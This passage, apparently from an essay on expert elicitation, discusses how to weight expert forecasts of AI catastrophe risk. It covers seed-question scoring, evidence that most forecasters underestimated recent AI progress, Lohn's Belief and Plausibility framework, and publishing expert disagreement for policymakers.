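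The tournament was also a weak test of whether forecasting skill is linked to worry. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so their skill differed little. Noise in individual scores would also make a link harder to detect. If the true correlation between skill and worry were 0.3, and only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, the expected correlation between scores and worry would be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation that could be distinguished from chance.

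On the AI questions, the two main groups did differ. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters, % | Domain experts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

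A simple scheme would weight each group by the probability it gave to these four outcomes. Treating the outcomes as independent would give the domain experts 65 times the weight of the superforecasters. If all four reflect a single fact about the pace of AI, the ratio falls to about 3. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, so a fair scheme would weight them about the same.

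An organiser would therefore have to decide which questions are relevant before knowing which group those questions favour. The AI questions are closer in subject to an AI catastrophe, but there are only four and they concern test scores. The full set tests judgement more broadly, but much of it is about hydrogen prices and missiles. In the smaller project, the domain experts were the worried group, so the choice of questions could change a pooled forecast of AI risk substantially.

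Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly. Such seed questions reward people for expecting continuity, whereas forecasting an unprecedented event requires judging when continuity will end. The unweighted median of the pooled forecasts beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation.

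### When nearly everyone is too slow

Performance weighting can identify the better experts only if the panel includes some. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The comparison included Todd's own forecasts, several of them made on a Forecasting Research Institute panel.

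| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
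| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so a scheme based on them would have favoured Todd over people whose forecasts were even less accurate.

Two more imaginary experts, C and D, show how the Classical Model would handle this. On ten seeds about AI progress, five true answers lie above C's 95th percentiles, four lie between C's median and 95th percentile, and one lies below the median. For D, seven lie above the 95th percentile and three lie between the median and the 95th percentile. C's statistical accuracy is 0.00026 and D's is 0.00000015. If their information scores were equal and there were no cut-off, C would receive about 1,700 times D's weight, but the combined forecast would still be much too slow. With the ice-sheet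 panel's cut-off of 0.01, neither expert would receive any weight.

The scores would still be useful, because the organiser could see from them that the whole panel was biased. Half the outcomes exceeded C's 95th percentiles, so a reader could treat those figures as rough medians for similar questions. No choice of weights could correct the panel's answers in this way, and equal weighting would have needed the correction just as much.

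It is much less clear how far to carry the correction. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. In the 2022 tournament, the people who underestimated AI overestimated progress in climate technology. So the error concerned what AI could do and may not extend to what societies would do with it, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on both. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare but could also bring better defences, so an organiser who multiplied every estimate of harm would be guessing.

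A forecaster can do relatively well on seed questions and still miss the target, as a case from mathematics shows. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but still gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because Todd suspected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. It was sensible to doubt that AI systems' success on the seed questions would carry over to the target, as one might with experts, but here the doubt seems to have made the forecast worse.

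As with the weekly COVID-19 forecasts, a score can still reflect a mistake that the forecaster has since corrected. Todd attributes many of the early errors to being unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, and to not seeing that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

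Recruiting people who err in the other direction would help more than reweighting those who share an error. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75 percent. A panel that included Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, would at least have had forecasts on both sides of the truth. Equal weighting would have counted their forecasts from the start, whereas performance weighting might have given them all the influence or none, depending on the seed questions.

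### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn doubts that a single probability is the right thing to ask for. Most uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance, and a probability does not separate ignorance from chance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is one in six. Up to four sides might have one, so its Plausibility is four in six. A person asked for a probability might reasonably say one in three.

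Lohn would have experts divide their judgement into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. The probability is

p = C ÷ (C + N).

Experts with very different views of the evidence can give the same probability. One who says 25 percent might think the evidence is nearly complete, with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance. Another might think there is hardly any evidence, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance making up the remaining 0.996. Two experts can also share a C of 0.0005 but give probabilities of 0.1 percent and 25 percent, because they differ only in how strong they find the evidence against a catastrophe.

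With Lohn's method, an analyst can record doubts about seed relevance by discounting an expert according to an assumed reliability. At a reliability of 30 percent, an expert's values of C = 0.2 and N = 0.8 become C = 0.06, N = 0.24 and I = 0.7. The probability is still 20 percent, but Belief falls to 6 percent and Plausibility rises to 76 percent. A panel could base the reliability partly on seed scores, and lower it further when the seeds were far from the target. A policymaker would then see a large gap between Belief and Plausibility, where the Classical Model might have produced a narrow range from one heavily weighted expert.

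Lohn acknowledges that combining such answers creates new problems. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe and the rest of their judgement is ignorance, the standard rules give a combined Belief of 32 percent, because two separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one of those rules gives about 4 percent. Both calculations treat the experts as independent, but AI experts have often read the same papers. When experts aren't independent, Lohn recommends another method, which gives a result closer to an average.

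Seed questions can't directly check Belief and Plausibility, either. The true answer to a seed question shows whether an expert's range contained it, but the strength of someone's evidence has no true value to check against. Lohn accepts that experts may be worse at stating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities because they have had less practice, and gives clearer communication as the main reason to adopt them.

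### Scoring on imperfect seeds or publishing the disagreement

One reason to score AI experts is that most experts in past panels have been overconfident, and nothing suggests that AI specialists are an exception. If organisers do not test them, officials will choose whom to listen to by seniority, fame and confidence, and nobody has shown that those are better guides than an imperfect set of seed questions. AI produces new, checkable facts faster than any of the other hazards, so organisers of AI panels have less excuse for having too few questions. They could also shrink the weights to reflect any doubt about the questions' relevance.

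Scoring the experts over the past two years would also have shown officials that outcomes were repeatedly above the experts' ranges, so they could have planned for faster progress long before anyone wrote a retrospective.

Opponents of weighting can reply that all this supports testing experts, but not using their scores to weight their forecasts. The only large comparison found no link between near-term accuracy and views of long-run risk. The experts disagree by a factor of more than 150, largely because they choose different precedents and trust long theoretical arguments to different degrees. Questions about next quarter's benchmarks don't test their choice of precedents or their trust in such arguments. A weighted figure would hide that dispute behind a calculation that few readers could follow. It would also invite pressure, because AI companies, their critics and governments all have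 a stake in the result, and whoever wrote the seed questions could tilt it without changing any forecasts.

Officials can sometimes make a decision from the published disagreement alone. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk. It would prevent a catastrophe in one case out of 50 if the worried group's estimate of 20 percent is right, and in about one case out of 8,300 if the sceptics' 0.12 percent is right. A cheap safeguard may be worth having under either estimate, and an extremely expensive one under neither, so officials need to decide whom to believe only about the safeguards in between. For those, they would want the experts' reasons, and each expert's record on the seed questions printed next to the forecast. For narrower targets, such as how much an AI system helps a novice hacker, a trial can supply seed questions of the same kind within months. An organiser could then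 compare weighted and unweighted forecasts against the next trial and keep whichever did better.
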